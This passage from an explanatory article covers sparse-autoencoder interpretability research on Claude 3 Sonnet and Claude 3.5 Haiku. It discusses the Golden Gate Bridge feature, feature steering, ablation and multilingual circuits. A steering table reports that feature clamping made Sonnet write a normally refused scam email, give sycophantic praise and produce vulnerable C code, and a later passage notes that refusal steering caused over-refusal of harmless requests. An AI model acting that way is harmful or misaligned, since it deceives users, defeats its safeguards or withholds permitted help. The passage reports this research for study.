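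Evidence that the feature responds to the bridge in other languages or in images therefore has to include how strongly it activates. A weak activation on a Japanese sentence would be little evidence of a response to the bridge, because the feature also activates weakly on many other things in English. Templeton and colleagues describe the activations on the six sentences as strong, which puts them in the range where the feature is specific to the bridge.

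### Neighbouring features

Templeton and colleagues measured how close two features are by the cosine similarity of their directions. The features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, the park at the bridge's southern end, were close to the bridge feature. Those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite National Park were further away, and those for tourist destinations elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still. Anthropic's announcement of the research also lists nearby features for things other than places, including the Golden State Warriors basketball team, the 1906 earthquake and Alfred Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*, which is set in San Francisco.

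Closer directions therefore tend to represent more closely related concepts, which could explain some of the weak activations. If the directions for Alcatraz and the bridge overlap, the model's activations on a passage about Alcatraz will have a component along the bridge's direction, even if the passage never mentions the bridge. The autoencoder's encoder can learn to suppress this component, but if it does so imperfectly, the bridge feature will be weakly active on text about Alcatraz.

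### Feature splitting

Which features exist depends on the size of the dictionary. The dictionary with about 1 million features has one for San Francisco. Templeton and colleagues found two narrower features in its place in the 4-million-feature dictionary, and eleven in the 34-million-feature dictionary. This is called feature splitting. The new features have related meanings and directions close to that of the original.

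Features split because of how autoencoders are trained. A small dictionary has to cover many subjects with few features, so a broad feature for San Francisco reduces the error more than a narrow one for one street. With more features, the autoencoder can have separate ones for particular places and represent each passage more accurately. The smallest dictionary also has a broad feature for tourist attractions, which responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, the Eiffel Tower, the Tower of Pisa and the Sistine Chapel.

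A dictionary of a different size might divide the same Sonnet activations differently, so the bridge feature is not simply the unit in which Sonnet stores the bridge. An even larger dictionary might split the bridge feature into one for the structure, one for its role in films and one for its name in East Asian scripts. Separate features for each language would therefore not prove that the model represents the languages separately, because they could be pieces of one broader direction.

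Larger dictionaries also contain concepts that seem to be missing from smaller ones. The two larger dictionaries have a group of earthquake features near the San Francisco features, but the researchers found no corresponding group in the same neighbourhood of the smallest dictionary.

### Gaps in the dictionary

Even 34 million features leave out much of the knowledge stored in Sonnet. To check whether a concept had a feature, Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five features most active on the last token. Sonnet then wrote a description of each feature from the text that activated it, and a person judged whether the description singled out the concept. The description "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just pass, but "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not.

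Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many parts of the city. But in the largest dictionary, the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

Whether a concept has a feature depends heavily on how often it appears in the training text. The researchers measured this relationship for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 examples of each. As a rule of thumb, a dictionary with N working features has an even chance of including a concept that appears about once in N tokens. That frequency is roughly once in a million tokens for the smallest dictionary and once in 12 million for the largest. A dictionary would need about a billion working features to have the same chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. These frequencies are approximate because the researchers counted matching words, so a count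 for the element lead also includes the verb.

The Golden Gate Bridge is a favourable example because people write about it so often. If the training text was mostly English, the dictionary might have no feature for a bridge that is famous only in Korea, even if Sonnet has learned a lot about it. Choosing examples from the dictionary's features could then make representations seem more widely shared between languages than they are.

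When a concept has no feature of its own, the model may still represent it, and so may the dictionary's reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large cities that are not capitals and one for places in New York state would together be enough to identify New York City. A London borough without its own feature might likewise be represented by a combination of several others. Finding a feature for every concept would be impractical with the methods of 2024. Anthropic said that it would take much more computation than training Sonnet had.

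## What happens when features in Claude 3 Sonnet are turned up or off

The bridge feature is strongly active on text in several languages and on photographs, but this doesn't show that Sonnet uses it. To test whether it does, Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature and looked at what Sonnet wrote.

The researchers gave Sonnet prompts in the chat format that its users see. For the published examples, they searched by trial for a strength for each feature that was high enough to change the output but low enough to leave it readable. Most experiments set the feature to between −10 and 10 times its highest activation in their data. At around 100 times, in either direction, the output usually broke down into nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

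### Golden Gate Claude

When the Golden Gate Bridge feature was set to 10 times its maximum activation, Sonnet started to identify itself as the bridge. Setting the transport infrastructure feature to 5 times its maximum made Sonnet mention a bridge when it otherwise would not have.

These results could easily have contradicted the researchers' descriptions of the two features. They had based the descriptions only on text that activates the features, then changed the features in conversations where they were inactive. The bridge feature might have had no effect there, or made Sonnet write about fog instead of the bridge.

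This change is far larger than any that ordinary text produces. The experiment shows that Sonnet's later layers respond to the direction in a way that fits the feature's description, but it doesn't show how much Sonnet uses that direction when processing an ordinary sentence about the bridge.

Sonnet claimed to be the bridge instead of just talking about it, which is also a little odd. A plausible reason is that the clamp acts on every token, including words like "you" in the user's question, so the bridge direction is strongly present even where Sonnet is representing itself.

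Later that week, Anthropic offered Golden Gate Claude, a version of Sonnet with the bridge feature turned up, on its website for 24 hours. Most of its replies mentioned the bridge, even when it wasn't relevant. When a user asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

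Anthropic stressed that it had neither told the model to pretend to be a bridge nor trained it on additional data, and called the intervention "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. That description is fair, since the intervention moves the activations along a single direction. But the effect on the replies was broad, extending even to a question about $10 that was unrelated to San Francisco.

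### Only English and code

Templeton and colleagues steered many other features. These are some of their examples:

| Feature | Clamped to | What Sonnet did |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic praise | 5× maximum | lavishly praised a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses" |
| Scam emails | 10× maximum | wrote a scam email, which it normally refuses to do |
| Unsafe code | 5× maximum | wrote a C program with a buffer overflow |
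| Internal conflict | 2× maximum | revealed a word that it had claimed to forget, and explained that it could not really forget it |
| AI assistant | −2× maximum | described itself as a person |

All the examples of turning features up or off in *Scaling Monosemanticity* use English prompts or computer code. The paper reports no experiment that clamped the bridge feature while Sonnet was writing Japanese, or changed it while Sonnet was processing an image. The claim that the feature works across languages and images is therefore based only on which inputs activate it.

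If someone clamped the feature during a conversation in Korean and Sonnet switched to English to write about the bridge, that would suggest that the feature is tied to English words in the output, even though it responds to Korean in the input. To test images, one could show Sonnet a photograph of the bridge, set the feature to zero and ask what the picture shows.

There is some reason to expect both tests to succeed, because images and text in every language pass through the same later layers. However, those layers also have to produce different words for each language. Anthropic's researchers later intervened on a newer model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in several languages.

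### The code error feature

In the smallest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues noticed a feature that was active almost continuously on a misspelled variable in a short Python function. The function was supposed to add two numbers named "left" and "right", but its last line said "rihgt".

The feature was also active on the same bug in C and in Scheme, a language that looks very different from Python and C. It was inactive when the same misspelling appeared in ordinary English, in walking directions that said to "turn rihgt", so it doesn't detect typos in general.

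The code error feature also responds to errors other than typos. It was active when a program divided by zero or tried to repeat a string −1 times, and on passages with array overflows, writes to a null pointer and an assertion that 1 equals 2. The researchers concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code, but they did not claim that it covers all of them, and they suspected that Sonnet has many features for different kinds of error.

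Few code features seem to be this general. Features for Python syntax also responded to some extent to Java, a fairly similar language, but not to Haskell. The researchers expected more abstract features to cover more programming languages, but had found only one concrete example, the code error feature.

To test its influence, they first gave Sonnet a Python session with a correct version of the function and a call to add 1 and 2. With the feature at 3 times its maximum, Sonnet continued the session with an error message, according to which Python cannot add two integers. (The message also contained a real person's name, which the researchers removed.)

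They then gave Sonnet the version with the bug and clamped the feature to −5 times its maximum. Sonnet would normally have predicted an error message, but it predicted 3, the result the function would have returned without the typo. When the researchers added the symbols that start a new line of Python, Sonnet rewrote the function with the spelling corrected. They call this last result delicate because it depended on the details of the prompt.

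This is better evidence than the bridge example because raising and lowering the feature had opposite effects, and both fit its description. But setting the feature to −5 does more than switch it off, and could outweigh other features that detect the same bug.

All of these steering examples are in Python. The feature also responds to errors in at least two other programming languages, but the researchers don't show that it influences Sonnet's output in those languages.

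A feature for addition provides evidence that steering can change which calculation a model carries out, not just what it mentions. The feature is active on the names of functions that add numbers, including those that do so by calling another function. Templeton and colleagues clamped it to 5 times its maximum and asked Sonnet what a program that multiplied 1 by 2 would print. Sonnet answered 3 instead of 2 and explained that the function returned the sum.

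### Removing features at their ordinary strength

Ablation sets a feature to zero rather than to an extreme value. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the unfinished text *John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels* and compared two possible next words, "sad" and "happy". They ablated one feature at one token, ran the model again, and measured how much the logit of "sad" (its raw score before the model computes probabilities) fell relative to that of "happy".

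This requires a separate run for every active feature at every token. A text of 15 tokens with 300 active features on each would take 4,500 runs. So the researchers also used a cheaper estimate, called attribution:

attribution = f × (d · g)

Here f is the feature's activation and d its direction, as before. The vector g is the gradient, which measures how much the difference between the two logits would change for a small change in each number of the residual-stream vector. If f is 2 and d · g is 0.3, removing the feature should reduce the lead of "sad" over "happy" by about 0.6. This estimate assumes that the effect is proportional to the size of the change, which is only roughly true, but the gradient has to be computed only once to estimate the effects of all the features.

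Both methods ranked the same two features highest. One responds when somebody wants to be alone, and it was active from the word "alone" onwards. The other responds to sadness and grief, and it was active on "John feels". The text never mentions sadness, so Sonnet had apparently inferred John's mood by its middle layer and used this to choose the next word.

Ranking the features by activation was less helpful. Apart from features that respond to the start of the text, the feature for wanting to be alone still came first, but one of the next two responded to "be" in phrases like "want to be" and the other to the word "alone".

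Another text, "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", required more steps to complete. The five features that most affected the answer "Sacramento" when turned off represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team. Someone looking only at the most active features would probably have missed some of these, since the Lakers feature ranked 70th by activity and the California feature 97th.

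When a control question was about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, turning off the features for Bryant and the Lakers still had large effects, but turning off those for California and Los Angeles did not. Ablation therefore identified features that mattered to the particular question, not just to the subject of basketball in Los Angeles.

Across the texts about John and about Sacramento, attributions had a correlation of about 0.81 with ablation effects, while activations had a correlation of only 0.12. The bridge feature's top rank by activation in the six Wikipedia sentences about the bridge is therefore weak evidence of how much it contributed to the next word. A feature can have a larger effect when it is more active and still have a smaller effect than a less active feature that is relevant to the answer.

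These results come from two texts, and the researchers call the one about Bryant somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, ablation mostly identified features that just represented the input or the output, perhaps because the interesting steps happened before or after the middle layer. The researchers report no ablation of the bridge feature in any language.

### Side effects

In October 2024, five months after Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured the effects of steering instead of relying on single examples. The researchers chose 29 features from the largest Sonnet dictionary, most of them related to social bias or politics, and steered each at nine strengths between −20 and 20. They measured Sonnet's general abilities with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. They measured bias with questions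 about nine kinds of social bias and a set of opinion questions on abortion and immigration.

Steering strengths between −5 and 5 had relatively little effect on Sonnet's test scores. Beyond that range, accuracy fell sharply. The range was about the same for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers. If these strengths are in the same units as the earlier ones, the Golden Gate Bridge example, at 10 times the feature's maximum activation, is well outside the range.

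Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, asked Sonnet to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and" while they turned up a feature for awareness of gender bias. At strength 0, Sonnet offered endings with both "he" and "she". At 5, it used "she" and discussed why people associate nursing with women. At 12, it ignored the sentence and talked about men in primary school teaching.

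Even inside the safe range, features had effects that did not match their descriptions. Raising the gender bias feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, but it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. A feature for immigrants taking people's jobs changed anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%.

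Anthropic's researchers found these features through the text that activates them, and concluded that a feature's effect on the output need not correspond to that text. This applies even more to a multilingual feature, because its description may come from English text while the effect of interest would be in another language.

The unexpected effects are not necessarily a defect of the features, though. Durmus and colleagues also used ordinary prompts to tell Sonnet which opinion to hold. Sonnet chose anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time when told to be generally in favour of abortion rights, and 51.45% of the time when told to be generally against abortion. It had probably learned from its training data that these opinions tend to go together, and steering one also affected the other. The researchers also applied steering to the whole prompt, not only to the reply, so it changed how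 Sonnet processed the question.

Turning up a feature for considering multiple perspectives reduced the age bias score by 17% at strength 5 and the disability bias score by 7%, with no clear loss of accuracy on the bias questions.

Another team found similar drawbacks in a much smaller model, Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that steering the model towards refusing harmful requests also made it refuse more harmless ones and do worse on tests of factual recall and reasoning.

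### Steering against simpler methods

A feature that changes the output is useful evidence about how a model works, even if other methods can produce the same change more easily. But comparisons with other methods show how well a typical feature's description predicts its effect, which a few chosen examples can't show.

Templeton and colleagues compared seven features that had worked well with alternative directions for the same concepts. They built each alternative by averaging Sonnet's activations on one or two examples that involved the concept and subtracting the average on examples that did not. In two cases the alternative worked about as well as the feature, and in the other five only the feature worked. The comparison favored the features, since the researchers had picked successful ones and used very few examples to build the alternatives.

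AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, made the comparison on many more concepts and gave the other methods labelled data to learn from. The features did badly. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, suspected that the problem lay in the choice of features and reran part of the test on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. The scores below are for two of the model's layers, and higher is better:

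| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (trains an edit to the activations) | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 (also trains an edit to the activations) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA (trains a small set of extra weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
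| SAE features, rerun with selection | 0.546 | 0.470 |

In the original result, simply asking the model to include the concept scored more than five times as high as steering with a feature.

Arad and colleagues distinguish features that mainly detect something in the input from features that mainly affect the output. To measure this, they apply the logit lens to a feature's direction, which gives the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly that are also on this list. For the output score, they turn the feature up while the model continues the neutral phrase "In my experience," and look at the highest-ranked token from the list. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the model knows V different tokens, they compute

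(1 − r/V) × p

and subtract the same quantity without steering. A feature scores close to 1 if turning it up makes one of its own tokens almost certain to come next.

Features rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. A feature in layer 8 that was active on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of practically zero. Turning it up a little did nothing, and turning it up a lot made the model write "school" repeatedly, as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature for hair in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and turning it up to the right strength made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

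In random samples from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, features in the first half of the model mostly had high input scores, features in the last third had higher output scores, and features in between had low scores on both. The Sonnet dictionaries come from roughly this middle region, but a low output score there doesn't mean that a feature has no influence. The score only counts tokens that the feature's direction promotes by itself, whereas a feature in the middle of a model can also act through later layers. The neutral phrase is also in English, so the score could miss a feature that mainly affects what the model writes in another language.

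When Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1, the AxBench scores rose to 0.546 and 0.470. The two- to threefold improvement they describe is relative to the original AxBench result. Their own rerun without selection already scored higher than the original, and selection improved the rerun's score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Selection also discards features, so the higher averages seem to cover fewer and probably easier concepts than the averages for the other methods. Prompting still scored about twice as high as the selected features.

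### Results from 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also argue that AxBench underestimated sparse autoencoders. They used labelled data to select and describe features, which then did almost as well as LoRA on the benchmark. Features can normally be found without labelled examples, and this method gives up some of that advantage. But when Jørgensen and Hansen used only the parts of their method that interpret features, they were surprised by how well the selected features' effects on the output still matched their labels. Careful descriptions may therefore predict effects better than the AxBench scores suggested.

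Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tried to predict how strongly one has to turn up a feature, using only the directions in the dictionary. They measured how many other features point in nearly the same direction and how close the nearest one is. These measures were moderately informative, with rank correlations of up to 0.546 in absolute value. In Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, the measures helped to predict whether a feature could be steered at all, but not which steerable features had to be turned up more. They were less informative in the deeper layers of both models tested.

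Neighbouring features also matter because of feature splitting, in which one feature divides into several similar ones. A common way to choose features for steering is to rank them by how closely their activations track a behaviour and take the top few. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that this ranking is not the best choice across several steering methods and tasks. Features whose directions resembled that of a probe, a direction trained to detect the behaviour, tended to steer about equally well, so adding the pieces of a split feature could improve the selection.

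The bridge feature may well have such pieces around it in Sonnet's dictionary too. If clamping the bridge feature in a Korean conversation had no effect, a researcher would still have to try clamping the neighbouring features before concluding that Sonnet represents the bridge separately in Korean.

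## One question in three languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The Sonnet experiments steered the model only on English text and code. Ten months later, several of the same researchers changed features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model at the time, while it was working in French and Chinese. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the same unfinished sentence in English, French and Chinese. The French version was *Le contraire de "petit" est "* (*The opposite of "small" is "*), and Haiku continued it with "grand". The sentence stops just after an opening quotation mark, so the next token should be the answer.

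The answer depends on three things that can vary separately: the operation (finding an opposite), the word it applies to (small) and the language. If Haiku processed each language separately, features found with an English prompt should be of little use for changing its answer in Chinese.

### Tracing links between features

The Sonnet dictionaries covered only the middle layer, so they could not show which features in earlier layers had activated a feature or which of those in later layers it affected. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder to follow a computation through all the layers.

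A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the vector that it reads. A transcoder reads what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out, so its features stand in for a step of the model's computation. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. For example, the predicted output of the MLP in layer 3 is

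ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the lists of feature activations in layers 1 to 3, and each D is a learned matrix that converts the activations of one layer into a contribution to layer 3. Training reduces the prediction errors of all the layers together, with a penalty that keeps most features at zero. Without these links across layers, a concept that matters throughout the model would probably need a new feature in each layer, which would make its path harder to follow. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features in total.

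Putting the transcoder's predictions in place of the MLPs produces a "replacement model" that computes with features. It is a rough copy. In a small 18-layer model, the copy's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of the tokens tested. (The researchers tested only tokens that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the easiest ones did not count.)

To study a particular prompt, they correct the copy by adding back whatever the transcoder missed, as error terms that nobody can interpret. They also reuse the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much information each attention head moves from each earlier token. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, although it may compute it differently.

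An attribution graph is a diagram of the corrected copy's computation. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the likely next tokens. The edge from one feature to another has the weight

edge = a × w

where a is the activation of the earlier feature and w is how much each unit of it adds to the input of the later one. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose that, on a prompt about the capital of Texas, a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 1.5 from a Texas feature, 0.8 from a feature for naming a capital and −0.3 from everything else. Its input is 2.0. Without the Texas feature the input would be 0.5, which might be too low to activate it.

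Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prune the graph, which typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers group similar features by hand. Lindsey and colleagues call their published diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". But they chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects of changing the features, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit those results.

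### From "petit" to "grand"

The graphs for the three languages have much the same structure. In French, the path is roughly as follows:

1. Early features respond to the particular French words. Haiku receives "contraire" as several tokens, which these features combine into one word.
2. The French words activate multilingual features. Some represent small size and are active on "petit", while others represent opposites and are active in the middle layers at the last token.
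3. The features for smallness and opposites lead to multilingual features for largeness.
4. Other features track the language. One kind is active when a quotation mark opens in French text, and another responds to the beginnings of French documents. Together with the features for largeness, they activate features that promote "grand".

The Chinese graph has the same multilingual groups in the middle, with Chinese features at both ends. English is somewhat different because the largeness features often have stronger direct links to "large" and "big" than to the corresponding words in other languages.

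Lindsey and colleagues call the middle groups multilingual because the text examples that activate these features come from many languages, and because 20 of the 27 features in the groups were active on all three prompts. But only 10 of the 27 remained in all three graphs after pruning. The other 10 that were active on all three prompts had too little influence in at least one language to survive, though some may have only just missed the cut-off.

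### The step that depends on attention

The graph doesn't show why the model reverses the meaning. It has edges from features for smallness to features for largeness, but a feature for smallness could just as well lead to another word for "small". Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the features for opposites cause this reversal by changing where attention heads get their information. Their graphs treat the attention patterns as fixed, so they can show which information moved between tokens but not why it moved.

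Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, later added this part. An attention head gives each earlier token a score, which depends on the vector at the current token (the query side) and the vector at the earlier one (the key side). The higher the score compared with those of other tokens, the more information the head moves from that token. Leaving out some smaller terms, the score is

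score = qᵀWk

where q and k are the two residual-stream vectors and W is a matrix from the model's weights. If q is a sum of features with activations fᵢ and directions dᵢ, and k is a sum of features with activations gⱼ and directions eⱼ, multiplying out gives one term for each pair:

score = sum over all pairs of fᵢ × gⱼ × (dᵢᵀWeⱼ)

Researchers can then sort the pairs by size and see which ones raised the score most. (For this analysis, Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on every layer, since a cross-layer transcoder makes it hard to tell which heads carried an effect.)

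On the French prompt, a limited set of attention heads carried the edges from smallness features to largeness features. Query-side features for "opposite" and key-side features for adjectives helped determine where these heads attended. When the researchers turned down the "opposite" features, "grand" became much less likely, and Haiku began to predict "petit" itself and words such as "peu" (little) and "faible" (weak). Turning down the adjective features had a similar but smaller effect.

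This fills the gap for French. Kamath and colleagues use the French prompt as their example, so it is less clear whether the same heads reverse the meaning in English and Chinese.

### Three swaps

An attribution graph describes the copy, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions by changing features in Haiku itself. They replaced one of the three parts of the task at a time:

| Change | Features replaced | Source of the new features | Haiku's answer |
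|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite to synonym | middle layers, at the last token | English prompt asking for a synonym of "small" | a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Small to hot | early features on the word for "small" | English prompt with "hot" instead of "small" | an opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| One language to another | first few layers, at the last token | features for the other language | an opposite of "small" in the new language |

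Changing a transcoder feature is more complicated than clamping a feature in Sonnet, because each transcoder feature writes to many layers. The researchers held the activations in a chosen range of layers at their changed values and ran the rest of the model from the end of that range. Direct effects within the range have to agree with the graph, so they aren't evidence that it is correct. The researchers therefore treat changes in Haiku's answer as the most important evidence.

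The first two swaps inserted features from English prompts, but the answers to the French and Chinese prompts still changed as intended and stayed in French and Chinese. Features that only promoted English words would not have had this effect.

The change from opposites to synonyms is slightly less convincing than it looks, because the researchers both suppressed the features for opposites and added features for synonyms. In the later experiment by Kamath and colleagues, turning down "opposite" features alone produced synonyms of "petit", so the added synonym features may have contributed less than the result suggests. The swap would still show that features for opposites found with an English prompt affect the answer in French and Chinese, since those were the features suppressed.

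The change from small to hot avoids this problem. Removing smallness might make Haiku's answer vaguer, but it would not produce a word for "cold". The information about heat had to come from the added features, and Haiku had to find the opposite and express it in the right language. Many features seemed to be active just on the words "hot" and "small". Lindsey and colleagues chose the ones with the most influence on the answer according to the graph, so the experiment doesn't show that a typical feature for "hot" would work as well.

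The language swap shows that the language features can change without disturbing the rest. In Gemma, however, Qian and Scherrer changed sparse features at the last token of the prompt and the output language stayed the same. Success may depend on the model, the dictionary and the layer. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports changing the output language through a small set of features in the final layers, whereas the features that worked in Haiku were in the first few layers.

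### Six times the normal strength

To get synonyms, Lindsey and colleagues had to set the new features to 6 times their activation on the English synonym prompt. The answer changed at about 4 times that activation. They describe the strength they used as unnatural.

This multiple has a different baseline from the ones for Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues set the bridge feature to 10 times the highest activation in their data, while the Haiku multiples are relative to the feature's activation on a single ordinary prompt. In an invented example where a synonym feature has an activation of 2 on that prompt and a maximum of 8 elsewhere, 6 times normal would be 12, or only 1.5 times the maximum. The actual maximum could be higher or lower.

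The strength needed limits the conclusion. If these features alone determined which operation Haiku performed, replacing them at normal strength should have been enough. It wasn't, so other parts of the model were probably still making an opposite more likely. The prompt still contained the word "contraire", and the transcoder misses part of what the MLPs compute. The large multiple may have been necessary to overcome this remaining influence.

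An extreme change can also disrupt a model in ways unrelated to the feature's meaning. That seems an unlikely explanation here, because a disrupted model probably wouldn't produce a French synonym on the French prompt and a Chinese synonym on the Chinese one.

The threshold of about 4 was also fairly consistent across the three languages. If the features had been mainly English, with weak links to French and Chinese, the French and Chinese prompts would probably have needed a much higher threshold. So the experiment is better evidence that the three languages share these features than that the features determine the operation by themselves.

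### Other prompts and models

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and describe their published cases as existence proofs and a biased sample. They also saw multilingual features carry out the main step in other simple prompts. But a question about the opposite of "small" has a short answer and close equivalents in all three languages. The model would probably share less of its processing across languages for a pun or a word with no good translation.

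Each graph also covers only one prompt. In a joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations compare an attribution graph to an execution trace, which records what a program did on one input, not the general rule it follows. They add that the error terms are often so large that researchers can't trace the important steps. The review also includes a graph for the same French prompt in Gemma 2 2B, which anyone can explore online.

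In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched more systematically for the same parts in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Their 54 prompts asked for the opposites of six words in each of nine languages. They traced MLP neurons instead of transcoder features, having found that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of SAE features.

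Hundreds of neurons strongly indicated the language of the prompt. Tens of others indicated the word in question, such as "hot", or the scale it belongs to, such as temperature. One neuron in one of the first layers responds to both the German "kalter" and the Spanish "fria", which mean "cold", according to its automatically written description. The neurons for words were mostly in the early and middle layers, and those for scales were only in the middle. Language neurons occurred throughout the model but were most common near the end.

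Most of this resembles what was found in Haiku, but Arora and colleagues found no single neuron for opposites in general and none that controlled the output language by itself. Haiku had a group of features for opposites, not a single one, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Llama could spread the operation over several neurons, or it could find the opposites of "hot" and "big" in partly different ways. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require swaps like the ones in Haiku, not just scores for how well a neuron indicates a word or a language.

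### Features shared by translated paragraphs

To find out how common multilingual features are beyond a few prompts, Lindsey and colleagues collected paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. They recorded every feature active anywhere in each paragraph. For each layer and each pair of languages, they computed the intersection over union (IoU) of the features active in the two versions of a paragraph. As a baseline, they computed the IoU for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

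The overlap between translations was low in the model's early and late layers and higher in the middle ones. This fits the path from "petit" to "grand". Early layers have to identify words in a particular language and late layers have to produce them, while the layers in between can work with meanings.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, also reports that Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does. The increase was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, the pairs that do not share an alphabet. English and French spell many words similarly, so features for pieces of words can produce some overlap without any shared meaning. Chinese has much less spelling in common with either language, so the increase for those pairs is better evidence that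 the shared features represent meanings.

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the shared fraction increases with scale, but a comparison of two models is weak evidence of a trend. The models may differ in their training data as well as their size. Each also needs its own dictionary, and one dictionary may split concepts more finely by language than the other. Because of such splitting, Lindsey and colleagues regard the sharing they find as a lower bound.

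Anthropic's summary also suggests that Claude can learn something in one language and apply it in another. Shared features would make that easier, but neither the overlap nor the swaps show that it happens. A direct test would be to teach a model a new fact only in French and then ask about it in Chinese.

### Overlap rises with text length

In September 2025, Adam Jermyn and Wes Gurnee returned to these measurements in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. They had noticed that IoU increases with the length of the text. This could mean that the model builds a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes more text, and that this representation is shared between languages. But it could also mean that accidental activations dominate the score.

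A simple calculation shows how accidents could have this effect. Suppose each feature has the same probability p of being active somewhere in a text, whatever the text is about. The probability that it is active in both of two texts is p², and the probability that it is active in at least one is 2p − p². The expected IoU is therefore about

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

For a short text with p = 0.05, the IoU is about 0.026. A longer text gives each feature more chances to be active. If p rises to 0.2, the IoU more than quadruples to about 0.11, even though the texts have nothing in common.

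To separate the two explanations, Jermyn and Gurnee took paragraphs in English and French and computed the IoU between the two first sentences and between the two last sentences. Last sentences are not longer than first sentences on average, so accidental activations should give both pairs about the same score. A representation that builds up during the paragraph should give the last sentences a higher score, because the model has read more by then. The last sentences usually scored higher.

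They then paired sentences from unrelated paragraphs, again comparing first sentences with first sentences and last with last. If the activations were accidental, position should make no difference. But the last sentences had less in common than the first sentences, as expected if the model was building up a representation of each paragraph's subject.

The unrelated pairs also help rule out position in the text as an explanation for the overlap. Features that respond to position could make the last sentences of two translations look similar, but they would do the same for the last sentences of unrelated paragraphs, which overlapped less. So as a paragraph goes on, its active features become more like those of its translation and less like those of other paragraphs.

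Part of this could be because opening sentences tend to be alike, since they introduce a subject, and because the model may have features for the start of any text. Both would increase the overlap between unrelated first sentences without any build-up of meaning. But they would not explain why translated last sentences overlap more than translated first ones. Jermyn and Gurnee tested only English and French here, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

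Because IoU varies with text length, a model has no single IoU between English and French. Two models can be compared only on texts of similar length, and isolated words or short sentences will probably show less overlap than whole paragraphs.

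## Open models: moving concepts between languages, and the role of English

The swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku carried a meaning from an English prompt into French and Chinese ones, but they all used one short question. Outsiders cannot repeat them because Anthropic doesn't publish Haiku's weights. Other researchers have run comparable tests, with more words and many more languages, on open models, whose weights anyone can download. These tests have led to a disagreement about whether the representation that languages share is neutral between them or is really English.

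### Number, gender and tense

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for features that respond to the same grammatical concept across languages. Grammar is a demanding case because languages mark the same distinction in very different ways. English makes "scientist" plural with -s, and Turkish makes "hemşire" (nurse) plural with -ler. A feature that responds to both plural endings can't just be responding to the spelling.

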